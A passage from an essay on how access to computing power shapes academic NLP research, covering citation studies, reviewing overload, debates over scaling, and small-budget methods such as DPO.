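Papers on popular topics might have both more GPUs and more citations, so Chen's team ranked each paper's citations against those of papers on the same topic from the same year. They also adjusted for the conference, the number of authors and the number of organizations. Among the 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 with full hardware details, a tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a citation rank 3.52 percentile points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). A group that went from one A100 to ten might therefore expect to move from the 50th percentile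 to between the 51st and 56th. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only another 0.4 per cent of the variation in rank. With OpenAlex's ranking instead, the rise was 1.26 points and could have been due to chance.

Percentiles hide differences at the top, where a paper with 5,000 citations may rank only slightly above one with 500. When Chen's team modelled the number of citations instead, a tenfold rise in capability was associated with 61 per cent more citations. Papers in the top fifth by hardware were 1.5 times as likely as others to reach the top 20 per cent by citations, and 2.1 times as likely to reach the top 5 per cent. Powerful hardware may therefore do little for an ordinary paper but improve the chance of producing a very influential one.

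Ranking papers within topics also leaves out one way hardware could help. Papers on LLM agents and code models used more GPU capability than papers on syntax or sentiment. If more GPUs let a group work on a topic that attracts more citations, the 3.52 points don't include that advantage.

The number of GPUs was more clearly linked to awards than their age was. A tenfold increase in GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award, though only 111 of the 5,357 papers in that analysis had won one. Chen's team found similar citation results when they repeated the analysis on papers from Findings.

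### What authors leave out of their papers

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, took a wider set of conferences and also asked authors what they had used. Foundation models are large pretrained models, including LLMs and models for images. The study relies on several different sets of papers:

| Set of papers | Number | Used for |
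|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers at eight conferences, 2022–2024 | 34,828 | Total against which to measure the growth of foundation-model research |
| Accepted papers on foundation models | 5,889 | Yearly shares, number of GPUs |
| The same, plus papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew | 6,517 | Authors' employers, how often papers report hardware |
| Papers covered by the author survey | 312 | Comparison of actual and reported hardware |

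Foundation-model papers made up 2.07 per cent of accepted papers in 2022, 10.29 per cent in 2023 and 34.64 per cent in 2024. At ACL the share rose from 5.8 to 59.5 per cent, and at NeurIPS from 0.4 to 15.7 per cent. The 2022 figures are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues searched for only a few phrases. Kostikova's team used a longer list of terms and picked out nearly five times the share of ACL papers for that year.

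Only about one in six accepted papers reported how many GPUs were used. Among those, the median was four and the mean was 46, because a few projects used enormous clusters. In the larger set, 4,851 papers had an academic as senior author and 1,425 had a company researcher, although Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university.

The survey shows how inaccurate such numbers can be. In late 2024, 229 first authors answered questions about 312 papers for a $20 gift card per response. They gave the number of GPUs for 288 of the papers. Two researchers who read the same 312 papers found a number in only 172, and the language model that Hao's team used for the full collection found one in 116. Most of the numbers the model didn't find were therefore not in the papers, but it also missed about a third of those the two researchers found.

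For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number its author reported. The numbers matched for 54 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated for 65, and fewer for 21. Some authors explained that they had run experiments that didn't make it into the paper, or had used several clusters and reported only the main one. The LISA project had the same kind of gap, on a much larger scale, between the compute used to train the final system and the compute used to develop it.

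Hao's team also found that institutions with more computing power tended to have more citations per paper. The link was modest when they counted GPUs and stronger when they used TFLOP/s, which also reflect chip speed. They acknowledge that reputation and connections could explain some of the link.

They also report that access to more GPUs is associated with higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences. Their data can't support this, because only ICLR released its rejected papers. Rejected papers at ICLR used somewhat less hardware on average than accepted ones, but the amounts used by the two groups largely overlapped.

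### Why the estimates differ

Jurgens found a large gap in citations between venues, while Chen and colleagues found a small one between papers with large and small machines. Jurgens's 75 per cent refers to citations plus one, on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, Chen's team found that a tenfold rise in capability went with 19 per cent more. Both results can be right, partly because the studies cover different papers. Chen's sample leaves out GPT-3 and Chinchilla, two of the most influential papers that needed a great deal of compute, because they appeared at NeurIPS and the sample contains only NLP conferences.

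None of the three studies includes work that companies never publish. The projects that use the most compute often produce no conference paper to count, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT without one.

Missing hardware data are also a problem, because only 38.5 per cent of the papers in Chen's collection gave both the type and number of GPUs. That share rose from about 15 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2025. If a group spends $20,000 running experiments through OpenAI's API, its paper may mention no GPU, and Chen and colleagues then leave it out. They found that papers with company authors were about as likely as others to report their hardware, which makes a bias between those two groups less likely. But authors with unusually small or large machines might still be less willing to mention them.

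Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to how good or useful the research is. A dataset can collect thousands of citations because everyone who uses it has to cite it, while a careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work may get forty.

Apart from the rejected papers at ICLR, the studies also cover only projects that succeeded. A student who needed 64 GPUs to test an idea but had only four might write about something else. If that paper did well, it would be evidence in Chen's data that people can have influence without much hardware, but none of the studies would include the paper she couldn't write. There is good evidence that four GPUs are enough to publish at a leading NLP conference, and that many well-cited papers needed no more, but it can't show how much better academics would have done with more GPUs.

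### More papers than reviewers

Recognition also depends on reviewers, and there are no longer enough of them. In a message on Underline's *EMNLP 2025* page, the general chair recalled that the first EMNLP accepted 14 papers. The thirtieth, in 2025, received 8,174 submissions, according to OpenAccept's *Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP)*, and accepted 1,811 papers to the main programme and 1,418 to Findings.

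In 2026 the numbers jumped. ACL Rolling Review handles submissions in cycles, and ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives these figures:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs, who oversee the reviews | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

At three reviews per paper, the average reviewer had about 3.7 to write in January and 4.8 in May. The editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and assigned extra reviews to authors with several submissions, and they admitted that these changes might make reviews worse. Many authors were angry because they had asked for a light load on a form that turned out to apply only to volunteers. The editors apologized for the confusion but said they could not reduce anyone's load because nobody else was available.

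During the final checks for ACL 2026, the program chairs found that more than 100 accepted papers had passed review despite citing publications that don't exist. According to ACL, a program flagged the suspicious references, people confirmed they were false, and the chairs then rejected the papers. For a tired reviewer, a badly tuned baseline or test questions in the training data are much harder to notice than invented references, which are easy to check.

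Accepted papers still have to compete for attention. ACL 2026 chose 504 main-conference papers for talks and cut each talk to eight minutes, plus two for questions. There were also 2,078 posters in San Diego.

In September 2026 ACL decided to limit the number of papers it reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) guarantees a review only to papers submitted with a qualified reviewer or chair, who must also vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. Each reviewer or chair can support two papers per cycle. Papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places. An author can submit at most 20 papers per cycle, and at most five as first author. The rules first applied to the October deadline for NAACL and COLING.

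The cap of 20 will affect only a handful of very prolific authors, but the requirement to bring a reviewer will affect many more. In May, 38 per cent of submissions, or about 6,500 papers, came from authors with no available publication record. A student in a large NLP group can ask a labmate or a professor to support her paper. A student whose university has no NLP group has to persuade someone elsewhere or rely on the lottery. The committee considered allowing newcomers one free submission but decided that this would not solve the problem, because most people with unsupported papers had submitted only one. It has widened the qualifications for reviewers and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

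Some authors will submit to other venues, such as COLM, a conference on language models. It received 2,939 submissions for its October 2026 meeting and accepted 856, or 29 per cent, according to Roman Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*. Klinger, an NLP professor at the University of Bamberg, had expected the conference to feel narrow, but it didn't. All 3,000 tickets sold. By his figures, 50 per cent of authors at ACL's 2025 meeting in Vienna came from China and 19 per cent from the United States, while at COLM, in San Francisco, 10 per cent came from China and 62 per cent from the United States. He attributes the difference mainly to travel, since Chinese researchers have more trouble getting to the United States than to Europe.

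Organizers have also tried to stop reviewers from penalizing small budgets. In its guidelines, which Hao and colleagues reproduce, COLM reminds reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute. It acknowledges that some small-scale results won't hold for larger models, and asks reviewers to take a chance on them anyway. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers against criticizing a paper only because it doesn't beat the current best score or lacks a comparison with a closed model. In May 2026 it offered them an optional program that checks draft reviews for these complaints, though reviewers can ignore its advice.

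## Is scale crowding out other research?

NLP researchers have clearly moved towards large models. Critics who say that scale is crowding out other research also claim that other topics have lost money, students or reviewers' goodwill because of this shift, and that some of the abandoned work would have been better than what replaced it.

Suppose ten groups used to add grammatical knowledge to translation systems, and eight of them now study LLMs. If the eight switched because their method had stopped helping, they were not crowded out. If they switched because reviewers had lost interest in grammar, the topic lost support, but the field is worse off only if the work would have produced useful results.

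### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of just over a page by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Computation-heavy methods also won in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

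Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. On that assumption, building human knowledge into a system is a good way to get a result before the project ends. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods can use more of it to keep improving after methods with built-in knowledge level off.

Suppose a doctoral student adds grammar rules to a translation system and gains as much accuracy as two doublings of the training text would give. If a rival without grammar rules doubles its training text every two years, it catches up in four years, about when the student graduates. The student could object that the rules would improve the rival's system too, so the lasting value of the work depends largely on whether the rules still add accuracy when a system has more training text.

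In machine translation, methods that improved small systems mostly didn't improve large ones. Saphra and colleagues recall that researchers often improved systems trained on little text by adding linguistic structure, and that Google tested the promising methods on its own much larger system. When Google retired that system, it still relied on a table of phrases, and none of the work on syntax or semantics had led to a lasting innovation there.

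The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks then used to label images had a built-in human insight that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need vastly more computation. People also design the network and label the training images, so in his view human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. He added that the push to learn everything from data was putting AI research beyond the means of even large university departments.

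Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton accepts that vision systems keep a few built-in ideas, including the one Brooks mentions, and he wants researchers to look for methods that discover things for themselves, which is still research. The attention operation came out of work on translation before the transformer existed, and Chinchilla beat Gopher because DeepMind had found a better way to use the same compute. But these are ideas about how to use computation, and they owe little to any theory of language. Brooks's reply is much more encouraging for people who design learning methods than for linguists who hoped that grammar would improve translation.

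Sutton also worries about crowding out, but on his account, work on scale deserved more support before 2010. He writes that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and calls the effort to build human knowledge into speech and language systems "a colossal waste".

Sutton's examples include chess and Go, where a program can generate more training data by playing itself for as long as its owner can pay for the computing. Nobody can generate a trillion words of real Quechua that way. Saphra and colleagues accept the bitter lesson only where data is plentiful. Sutton's essay is also about which methods will perform best, and some researchers have other goals, such as understanding how children learn grammar.

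### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals (*The Hardware Lottery*, 2020).

In "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker's main example of an idea held back by hardware is neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by 1989, including backpropagation, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Researchers had invented it in the 1960s and reinvented it twice. But ordinary processors could not move data fast enough for the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. GPUs could, although manufacturers had developed them for graphics. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later another team did it with two cores and four GPUs.

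Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to build.

Researchers eventually returned to neural networks, which showed that the field had neglected a useful idea. We have no such evidence for ideas that are still neglected, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her more recent example is capsule networks, a design meant to fix weaknesses in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. This makes them hard to test, but it doesn't show that they would have succeeded if they had been easier to test.

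*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could be a similar case in language. A diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage at once, instead of adding one token at a time. Chips designed for transformers may lead researchers to neglect this approach. The example is imperfect because many text diffusion models are themselves transformers.

Better evidence would come from training both designs at several sizes and counting operations instead of hours, so that neither design suffers from a poor fit with the chip. Here are invented losses for two designs:

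| Compute | Established design | Rival design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 10 units | 2.70 | 2.81 |
| 100 units | 2.43 | 2.38 |

Suppose a rival method performs worse than the standard one at two model sizes but better at a third, larger size. A university group that can afford to test only the first two would probably report that the rival is worse, though a careful reader might notice that its loss falls faster as the models grow. Even then, a company would need good reason to design hardware for it, because a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to Hooker.

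Gururaja and colleagues found a similar effect with software. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one interviewee said. Interviewees remembered spending about 90 per cent of their time rewriting other people's methods from scratch before there were shared tools such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's library. With those tools, a new student could start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months.

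Gururaja and colleagues call such tools implicit funding. A student who fine-tunes a standard model benefits from months of other people's work, while one who tries an unusual design may have to write the code herself. The second student's project now takes much more work than her labmate's, even though nobody has cut her grant. This seems to me the clearest way unusual work could lose support without anyone deciding it should.

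### Meaning and social costs

Bender and Koller used their octopus thought experiment to argue that a model trained only on text can never learn meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. If they are right, making the model larger will not help, and people who want computers to understand language should be working on something else.

In their story, the octopus eventually cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the two people. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender told Quanta Magazine that Koller had suggested writing a peer-reviewed paper to end an argument Bender kept having on Twitter, but that the argument continued.

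One answer to Bender and Koller's thought experiment is that the octopus had very little to learn from. It heard only two people's messages, whereas an LLM's training text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and people in trouble. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about the bear attack in their example. Many leading models also learn from images, and post-training rewards them for correct answers, so they differ from the text-only learners that Bender and Koller described.

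The octopus story was a poor prediction of what language models would be unable to do. Its claim about what "understanding" means is harder to refute, because someone who holds it can always say that the model gave the right answer without understanding it. Bender still thinks that replacing other systems with chatbots is a dead end. But a researcher choosing between projects mostly needs to know what the models can and can't do, and the critics of 2020 were too pessimistic about that.

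"Stochastic Parrots" relied less on the argument about meaning. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, had asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the risks of ever-larger language models, because people around her kept pushing to build one bigger than OpenAI's. The paper they wrote with others discussed the energy and money that large models require, the biases in web text, and datasets too large to check properly. It recommended that researchers weigh the costs before building a model, choose and document data more carefully, and pursue research directions other than larger models.

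Replies to the paper were mixed. Google researchers disputed some of the energy estimates behind such arguments. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought the paper raised points people should be thinking about, and she remembered that year as when NLP researchers suddenly began to worry that they had neglected all but about five languages. But she disliked how the field took sides over the paper, and left Twitter because of the stress.

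These concerns remain even as models improve. Post-training has reduced crude failures such as GPT-3's answer that women should not be allowed to vote. But Llama 3.1 was trained on about 50 times as much text as GPT-3, so its training data takes far more work to check, and outsiders usually can't see such data at all. Far more people now use the models, so even rare failures affect many of them.

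### What researchers believed in 2022

The survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) is the best record of what the field thought just before ChatGPT. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each.

In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover the 327 who had written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of all authors who met that criterion. Americans made up 58 per cent of this group but 35 per cent of ACL members, while people in China made up 3 per cent of the group but 9 per cent of members. Nearly three quarters worked or studied in academia. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, where strong views on scale were probably common.

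| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
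| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

Respondents thought belief in scale was nearly three times as common as it was. This mistake could help crowd out other work by leading researchers to follow a trend that few of them like. A student who wants to study syntax may choose LLMs instead because she thinks reviewers care only about scale, while the reviewers may think that scale is all she cares about.

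But I suspect the table exaggerates how wrong people were. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, each 20 points wide. Someone with no idea would probably pick the middle one, which counts as 50 per cent. All the average guesses in the table are between 47 and 65. So the largest errors will tend to appear where actual opinion was most lopsided, even if many people were unsure rather than mistaken.

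The 17 per cent figure also needs some care, because it refers to the extreme claim that existing techniques, with whatever data and compute might become available this century, would be sufficient for any important practical problem in NLP. Somebody could reject this claim and still think that scale mattered more than anything else.

In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, including 82 per cent of academics and 58 per cent of people in industry. Of all respondents, 82 per cent expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. People who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think there was too much focus on scale. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between any two questions from different parts of the survey, but it was still moderate, and many people held one view without the other.

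Respondents also chose where they expected the most influential advances of the next decade to come from. The most popular answer, picked by a third, was new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12 per cent had predicted that this answer would be the most popular, while most had predicted hardware and data.

The survey can't settle whether scale is crowding out better work. The respondents knew the field well, but many were judging a trend that threatened their own topics. The survey also closed about five months before ChatGPT came out, and some respondents have surely changed their minds since.

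### Do such gaps pass?

Saphra and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that academics have closed a gap in scale before, when they caught up with Google's n-gram models in 2013. In the meantime, researchers made progress on problems where money mattered less, such as collecting texts in neglected languages and finding better ways to judge translations. They see early signs of a similar recovery now, including large collaborations that pool computers and new research on efficient training.

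Heafield's team used less than 1/1,100 of the machine time per word that Google had needed for its more carefully smoothed model. If computers had doubled in power every two years, six years of progress would account for a factor of eight. The rest came from better software and a larger machine than Google's ordinary ones. One good program could close the gap because Google's method had left so much room for improvement.

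Today's gap is larger. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 times as many as a machine with eight. If the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a university that can afford only the smaller machine would need about 27 years to match a cluster of that size that a company switched on in 2024. Better algorithms could shorten this, but companies can use those too. Companies are also still building larger clusters. In the n-gram years, each gain required twice as much text, and well-funded groups soon looked for easier gains elsewhere. Saphra and colleagues note that the computation used to train LLMs has doubled in less than a year, much faster than hardware improves.

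Their argument works better for a fixed level of ability. BERT was out of reach for many small labs when it came out, but by 2021 it ran on an ordinary laptop. The same is happening with more recent models. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites many reports that open-weight models small enough for modest home hardware are now useful coding agents, not far behind the best closed models of late 2025. So academics can expect to reach any given level of ability within a few years, but not the level that companies will have by then.

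Another problem with the story of 2013 is that academics caught up on n-gram systems only a few years before neural systems replaced them. That same year, Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom revived a 1990s idea for translating with neural networks alone. Holger Schwenk and colleagues had already put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but few people followed until about 2014.

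I think this part of the history is more useful. It suggests that a field should keep some unfashionable work going, because nobody knows which of it will suit the next hardware. Saphra and colleagues recommend something similar, though they warn that history does not always repeat.

Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described NLP as moving in cycles. After a breakthrough, people rush to apply the new method to every task they can find, which one interviewee called "land grab stuff". When the easy results run out, more researchers look for the method's flaws or try something new, until the next breakthrough. Interviewees thought little of the work done in the first phase, but it attracts citations. One joked that you could find his own work of this type by sorting his publications by number of citations.

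Researchers disagreed about scaling. Some thought it was an obvious recipe that anyone with enough GPUs could follow. Others said training a large model takes far more skill than people realize, or that the results had been surprising. Several thought this cycle was different from earlier ones because the field had concentrated so heavily on one approach. One said "everybody collapses on this one approach" and everything else gets abandoned.

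The sample may make the cycles look more reassuring than they are. Gururaja's team found many of its 26 interviewees through recommendations from other interviewees, and most of the 26 were at North American institutions. The team did not interview people who had left the field during an earlier shift.

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, doubts that the field will correct itself as it used to. In a keynote at ACL in July 2026, which Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* summarizes, he said that interest used to swing between approaches like a pendulum. He thinks this self-correction no longer works because power is concentrated and researchers have converged on methods that need enormous resources.

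Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, answered with a passage he and Ken Church wrote in 2021. They compare research communities to migrating herds, some of which shrink almost to nothing and then grow again. They write that the next dominant fashion can always be seen in communities that seem marginal at the time.

Liberman may be right that the ideas survive, but the people on the margins also have to convince everyone else. Schwenk's successors could do that with hardware a university could buy. Today, someone with a rival to the transformer might have to show that it still works at a size only a company can afford, since methods that look good in small experiments often fall behind in large ones. I'm inclined to side with Resnik, at least for new kinds of model. For new questions, such as how people from different cultures use a chatbot, the old cycle could work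 much as before.

### Has scaling stopped working?

The dispute might resolve itself if scaling were about to stop improving models, as people have been predicting for some time. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, discussed an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on this view, which had become common by December of that year. No company had made a convincing leap beyond GPT-4 in nearly two years, so many people had concluded that larger models had stopped bringing improvements and that companies would have to use compute for longer answers instead.

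Hooker has since made a broader case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters does better than Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion does better than BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

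But comparing parameters alone understates the compute used to train the small Llama. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, that is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama had about 1/22 of the parameters but used nearly a fifth of the compute. This is still a large improvement, and much of it must have come from better data and methods. BLOOM is a weaker example because it had only about two training tokens per parameter, and the Chinchilla results had already implied that such a model was far too large for its training text. Developers also often train small models on text written by larger ones, so some of a small model's success may depend on large models that others trained.

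Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two well-known researchers who think progress will take more than scale. Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects research to matter more again. Both have a stake in the answer because they now lead new companies that depend on other approaches working, but they also know large models far better than most researchers do.

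Progress in language models has not slowed so far, and people who expected it to stall in 2024 were wrong. In 2026, models can work through many long, complicated tasks without supervision. When OpenAI gives its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they complete nearly half of them. The AI newsletter Transformer concludes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

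LeCun and Sutskever were right that pretraining a larger model was no longer the only way forward. Much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer answers. These also use a lot of compute, so "scaling" now covers more than it did in 2020, and it is harder to say what would count as its end. LeCun and Sutskever may also prove right about the distant goal of matching or exceeding people at everything, but that wouldn't mean larger budgets had stopped helping in the meantime.

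Academics would be unwise to plan on a slowdown. The return to research that Sutskever expects may not help them much either, because he expects it to use very large computers. But steady progress from scaling doesn't mean that a professor should work on it. If several companies are each spending billions of dollars to make models larger, one more university group will add very little, whereas it might be a tenth of all the people in the world studying how a particular language marks tense.

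### What the field should do instead

People who think the field is missing something disagree about what it is. Resnik thinks the field has lost interest in language itself. In his keynote he described a "success catastrophe", in which researchers treat language mainly as a way to get information into and out of AI systems. He also thinks that new methods have displaced earlier knowledge, and that preparing students for industry jobs has become more important than adding to human knowledge. He warned that if this continues, ACL will become just another machine-learning conference.

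Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University wants NLP to focus more on the people who use its systems. He argued this on a panel about new missions for NLP at EMNLP in Budapest in October 2026, with Mor Geva, Lillian Lee and Raymond Mooney. The panellists had agreed beforehand that a panel without disagreement would be boring, so he chose some deliberately provocative positions. In *Thoughts On the State of NLP*, Hovy (2026) says he thinks the trouble is that researchers mistake better benchmark scores for scientific or social progress, as they did long before LLMs. He doesn't blame the transformer.

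He argues, for example, that a model can't be safe in general, because the same answer may be harmless for one person and harmful for another. A test that leaves out the user measures only what the model does. He compares such a test to a crash test with a seven-foot, 100-pound dummy. He'd like NLP researchers to learn methods from economics and other social sciences, instead of doing what he calls worse versions of other fields' work. He also wants ACL to cut its submission deadlines to one or two a year, since frequent deadlines encourage people to publish small, temporary improvements.

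Steven Bird, whose work with speakers of under-resourced languages Hovy praises, is more hostile to the field's direction. In a short paper in the *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), he argues that "Big AI" is accelerating a "metacrisis" and asks what researchers can do about it. ACL published the paper at its main conference, so the field still makes room for people who reject its direction.

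The special theme for next year's meeting is more cautious. ACL's *Main Conference Papers*, the call for ACL 2027, invites work on "homogenization and knowledge collapse in LLMs". The organizers worry that models give everyone similar answers and reduce differences between cultures. The theme concerns what models write and doesn't directly address whether research topics have become too similar. But it does invite linguists, cognitive scientists and sociologists to take part, though like most criticism of LLMs, it will also produce more papers about them.

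Resnik, Hovy and Bird would probably give very different answers if a funder asked them which projects scale had displaced. Resnik might name a study of grammar, Hovy an experiment with users, and Bird a project that a language community runs for itself. This makes it harder to test the claim that scale is crowding out other research. "Other research" covers many kinds of work, and funding one kind would do nothing for the rest.

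### What lost support, and was it better?

Some evidence, mostly from individual accounts, suggests that other work has lost support. One researcher Gururaja's team interviewed said that anyone who tries to break with the current approach will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Another had watched colleagues from linguistics leave NLP because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that he would most enjoy studying odd corners of grammar and human thought, but that any professor with a connection to AI now gets typecast as an AI person. He added that he is happy to work on AI because it is one of the most useful things he can do.

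Critics of LLMs can lose support as well. In late 2023 Yejin Choi published a paper showing that the latest GPT models became sharply worse at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. People who had done no experiments themselves asked her whether she had done hers correctly. She spent much of 2024 studying what the models could and couldn't do, then turned more of her attention to other problems because she didn't want to be known only for finding fault.

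None of these accounts includes figures on grants or acceptance rates by topic. A conference could check for bias by comparing how often its chairs accepted parsing papers and LLM papers with the same reviewer scores. This would miss any bias in the scores themselves, but it would be better than the present evidence.

Unusual work was also hard to fund before LLMs. Senior researchers in Gururaja's study remembered when DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave out "patient money" without asking for particular results. After a new director took over in 2001, the agency wanted better scores every year. Some of them think this kind of funding led the field to neglect neural networks, which now dominate NLP, until about 2011. Others credited measurement with getting the field to drop elegant methods that didn't work.

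The claim that the lost work would have been better depends heavily on what "better" means. If it means more accurate, critics have had few examples since 2018 of a displaced method that went on to beat large models across many tasks. Some exceptions exist on narrow tasks. Paolo Gajo and colleagues reported at ACL 2026 that LLMs do worse than a type of parser at extracting complicated sets of relations from text when both learn from labelled examples. This would have been hard to discover if the field had no parsing specialists left.

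The case is stronger, though harder to prove, if "better" means that we would understand more. Hovy mentions a 2020 paper by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who proposed testing language systems as programmers test software, with many small checks of specific abilities. A check might replace one name in a sentence with another to test whether the system's answer changes when it shouldn't. ACL gave the paper its best-paper award and many later papers cite it, so Hovy exaggerates in complaining that the community then forgot about it. But most researchers did go on comparing models mainly by their overall scores, and they now have trouble explaining what those scores mean. Universities can still afford this kind of testing research, as they could in 2020.

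## What academic labs do with small budgets

Many NLP papers still require very little hardware. Chen and colleagues found that 35.9 per cent of the main-conference papers that gave a GPU count in 2025 used one or two GPUs, down from 49.5 per cent in 2020. With one or two GPUs, a lab can invent a method, train a tiny model, adapt a large one or study a model that someone else built. Some of this work has changed how companies train their largest models, although some findings have turned out to have little bearing on large models.

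### The advice of 2023

Worried academics gave each other plenty of advice in the year after ChatGPT came out. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) lists survival strategies for "depressed AI academics", most of which have drawbacks. Togelius and Yannakakis, both tenured professors who work on AI for video games, wrote it mainly for junior colleagues. One strategy was to try scaling anyway, but $50,000 of cloud computing wouldn't go far when a recent Minecraft-playing agent had needed nine days on 720 GPUs. Large projects also need several people to work on one system for years, while each doctoral student needs first-author papers.

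They were more hopeful about small models, analysis of released models and ideas that shouldn't work in theory. They also suggested research that a company's publicity department would block. One of them had worked on an autocomplete system built on the assumption that its user writes like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd gay erotica.

*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents 45 research directions in 14 areas from the students' perspective. The 22 members of a University of Michigan lab, most of them students, developed the list from ideas on sticky notes. Each direction had to be big enough for a thesis and feasible on a university's computers without a paid API. They left out work on building LLMs, and tasks where LLMs merely lagged at the time. *Defining a New NLP Playground* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) added more than 20 dissertation topics.

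Some of the Michigan group's topics soon became dated. For reasoning, the group suggested combining neural networks with symbolic methods or with tools such as calculators. Companies did give models tools, but they also made large gains by scaling up reinforcement learning. The group noted that general LLMs translated less well than specialized systems, but three years later that was no longer safe to assume. Its suggestion to study how children learn language from so little input has held up much better.

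In December 2023, Sebastian Ruder recommended five research directions in NLP News: efficient methods, small-scale problems, settings with little data, evaluation, and reasoning. He repeated a comparison Chris Manning of Stanford had made at EMNLP: nobody expects aerospace students to engineer a new airplane during their studies. Ruder expected academics to test methods on small models and release the code so that others could try them on larger ones. This advice about how to work has held up better than most of the lists of research topics.

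### A method that went from GPT-2 to Llama

Ruder's example was direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that three Stanford doctoral students, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, published in 2023 with three professors. DPO changed the stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better.

Until then, developers usually trained a second model on the pairs to predict which responses people would prefer. The main model then wrote new responses, the second model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. This process took a lot of memory and was easy to get wrong.

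Rafailov and colleagues showed that the second model was unnecessary. The reinforcement-learning stage has a known best solution, in which the score of a response depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. The score also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The main model can therefore learn from the pairs directly, by minimizing

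loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model now gives to the better and worse responses, and q_w and q_l are the probabilities it gave them before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

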